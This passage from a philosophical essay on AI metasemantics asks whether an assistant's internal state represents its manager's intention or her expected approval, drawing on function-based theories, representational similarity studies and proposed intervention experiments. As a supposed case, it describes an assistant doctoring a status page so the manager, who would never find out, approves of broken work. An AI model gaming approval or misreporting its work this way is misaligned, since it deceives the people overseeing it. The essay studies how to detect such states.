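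Grindrod argues that a word's function helps explain why a language model produces it, because training has made the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people use the word. By contrast, if an ant happened to trace the word "zero" in the sand, the word's function would not explain why. A program that chose each word only by looking at the one before it would also be too crude for its output to be explained by the functions of words. Grindrod says the proposal needs further investigation, partly because the model, unlike human speakers, relies on an analysis of vast amounts of text.

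If Grindrod is right, the assistant's sentence "You want customers to be served" is about the manager and her customers, but it doesn't follow that G is about what she wants. The assistant could describe her intention correctly in English while the state that controlled its actions was about her approval. So we can't find out what G is about just by asking the assistant.

### Functions that come from people's purposes

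*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, rejects the appeal to training history that it attributes to Butlin, to Coelho Mollo and Millière, and to Goldstein and Levinstein. It proposes that an AI system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to this.

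A component can have such a function even if its engineers don't know what it does. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but on this view the minerals had the function of forming them, because the plates made the concrete last, as its makers intended. Similarly, part of a neural network can have the function of carrying information about something even if no engineer has noticed it, and it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

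The main argument against relying on training history is that it doesn't fit the aims of researchers who study the insides of AI systems. They want to predict failures and make the systems serve people better, so they need to know how a component contributes to the tasks people use the system for now, which may differ from what training reinforced it for. The author also points out that AI systems are artefacts, which people make for their own purposes.

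The proposal seems to give the answer most people would want about G. If people use the assistant to carry out their intentions, and G contributes by carrying information about those intentions, then G is about them, even if training rewarded approval. But this makes G like Dennett's coin tester, whose state changed meaning when the machine was moved to Panama. If another company used the same model to keep its customers pleased, G could be about approval, even though nothing inside the model had changed.

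The purpose of the whole system also doesn't determine what G contributes. The manager usually approves when the assistant does what she intends, so a state that carried information only about her approval would often help the assistant do what she intends. Someone who thinks G is about approval could therefore accept the proposal's whole account of the assistant's purpose.

The abstract doesn't discuss the possibility that the human intentions are indeterminate. If they are, and components get their functions from those intentions, the content of the AI's states must be indeterminate too. Suppose the company that sells the assistant intends it to be helpful, and nobody there has distinguished doing what users intend from doing what users approve of. If this makes the company's intention indeterminate between the two, the proposal gives no reason to say that G is definitely about one of them.

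Indeterminacy in the manager's own intention could also make the content of the assistant's states indeterminate. Suppose another state in the assistant has the job of stopping its work once the manager's goal has been reached. If it is indeterminate whether she is using the assistant to prevent failed requests or to get customers served, it is also indeterminate which of these outcomes the state represents. A theory based on training history has less of this problem, because the ratings that reviewers gave are definite facts whatever anyone intended. But those facts seem to favour the view that the state represents approval.

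### Similar states in different models

Researchers sometimes compare models to draw conclusions about what they represent. They measure how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs in a set, then check whether the same pairs produce similar activations in another model. According to Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024), models become more alike in this way as they grow because they are all approaching the structure of one reality. Landau and Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that such similarity doesn't show what the models' states represent.

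Suppose that two companies' assistants go into similar states when they consider two honest repairs, and into a very different state when they consider a doctored page that the manager would notice. The two models would match whether their states were about the manager's intention or her approval. Landau and Keren call this Fodor's disjunction problem. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models produce more chance matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

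Similarities between a model and the world raise a related problem. In several language models, words for similar colours produce similar activations, so the activations are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. But such correspondences are easy to find, as with the rival mapping for the bees' dance. Iwan Williams holds that a correspondence gives a state content only if the system's processing is sensitive to it and it helps explain the system's success.

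### How to separate intention from approval

Iwan Williams describes how one could test whether a model relies on facts about the world or only on patterns in text. The two can differ for capital cities, since people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the patterns in text more closely, and see which change improved its performance more. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They shifted two models' activations for a city away from those that matched its real location, and the models got worse at naming the city's country. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare this effect with that of changing the fit to patterns in text.

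To apply this method to intentions, researchers would need cases in which one candidate content holds and another does not. They could start with one request, change one thing they tell the assistant, and see whether G changes.

| What the researchers change | If G is about her words | If G is about expected approval | If G is about her intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reword the request without changing its point | may change | stays the same | stays the same |
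| They add that she will look only at the status page | stays the same | changes | stays the same |
| They add that she has changed her mind, but that a colleague will rate the work by her original request | stays the same | stays the same | changes |

The researchers should sometimes make the assistant infer her intention, for example from her request to repair the broken log, because a state that responded only when they stated the intention outright might be about their sentence rather than her intention. They would then have to alter G directly, as researchers did with the Othello network, and check that the assistant's choices changed to match.

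Researchers would also need a measure of success. Iwan Williams takes it from the model's training, but people disagree about whether feedback trains a model to do what people intend or to win their approval. His discussion suggests that researchers may not need to settle this. A model that had to imitate someone with poor knowledge of geography might start from the real capitals and then change some of them. Similarly, the assistant might first represent what the manager intends and use that to predict what she will approve of. Researchers could therefore use ratings as the measure and still find a state about her intention, if making the state match her intention more closely improved the ratings more than making it match what she will approve of.

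If the assistant had separate states representing what she intends and what she will approve of, the researchers would also have to find out which of them controlled its choices. An assistant might doctor the page because she would never find out, even though it represented her intention accurately.

Even these tests would not rule out one rival hypothesis, that G is about what she would approve of if she knew everything the assistant had done. The difference between that and her intention may matter little to an interpretationist, because on that view her reactions to the full facts help to settle what she intends. It could matter on Dretske's theory, since Ana and Bea may have different intentions even though they would react in the same way. If they do, an assistant that went by their reactions would attribute the same intention to both and be wrong about at least one.
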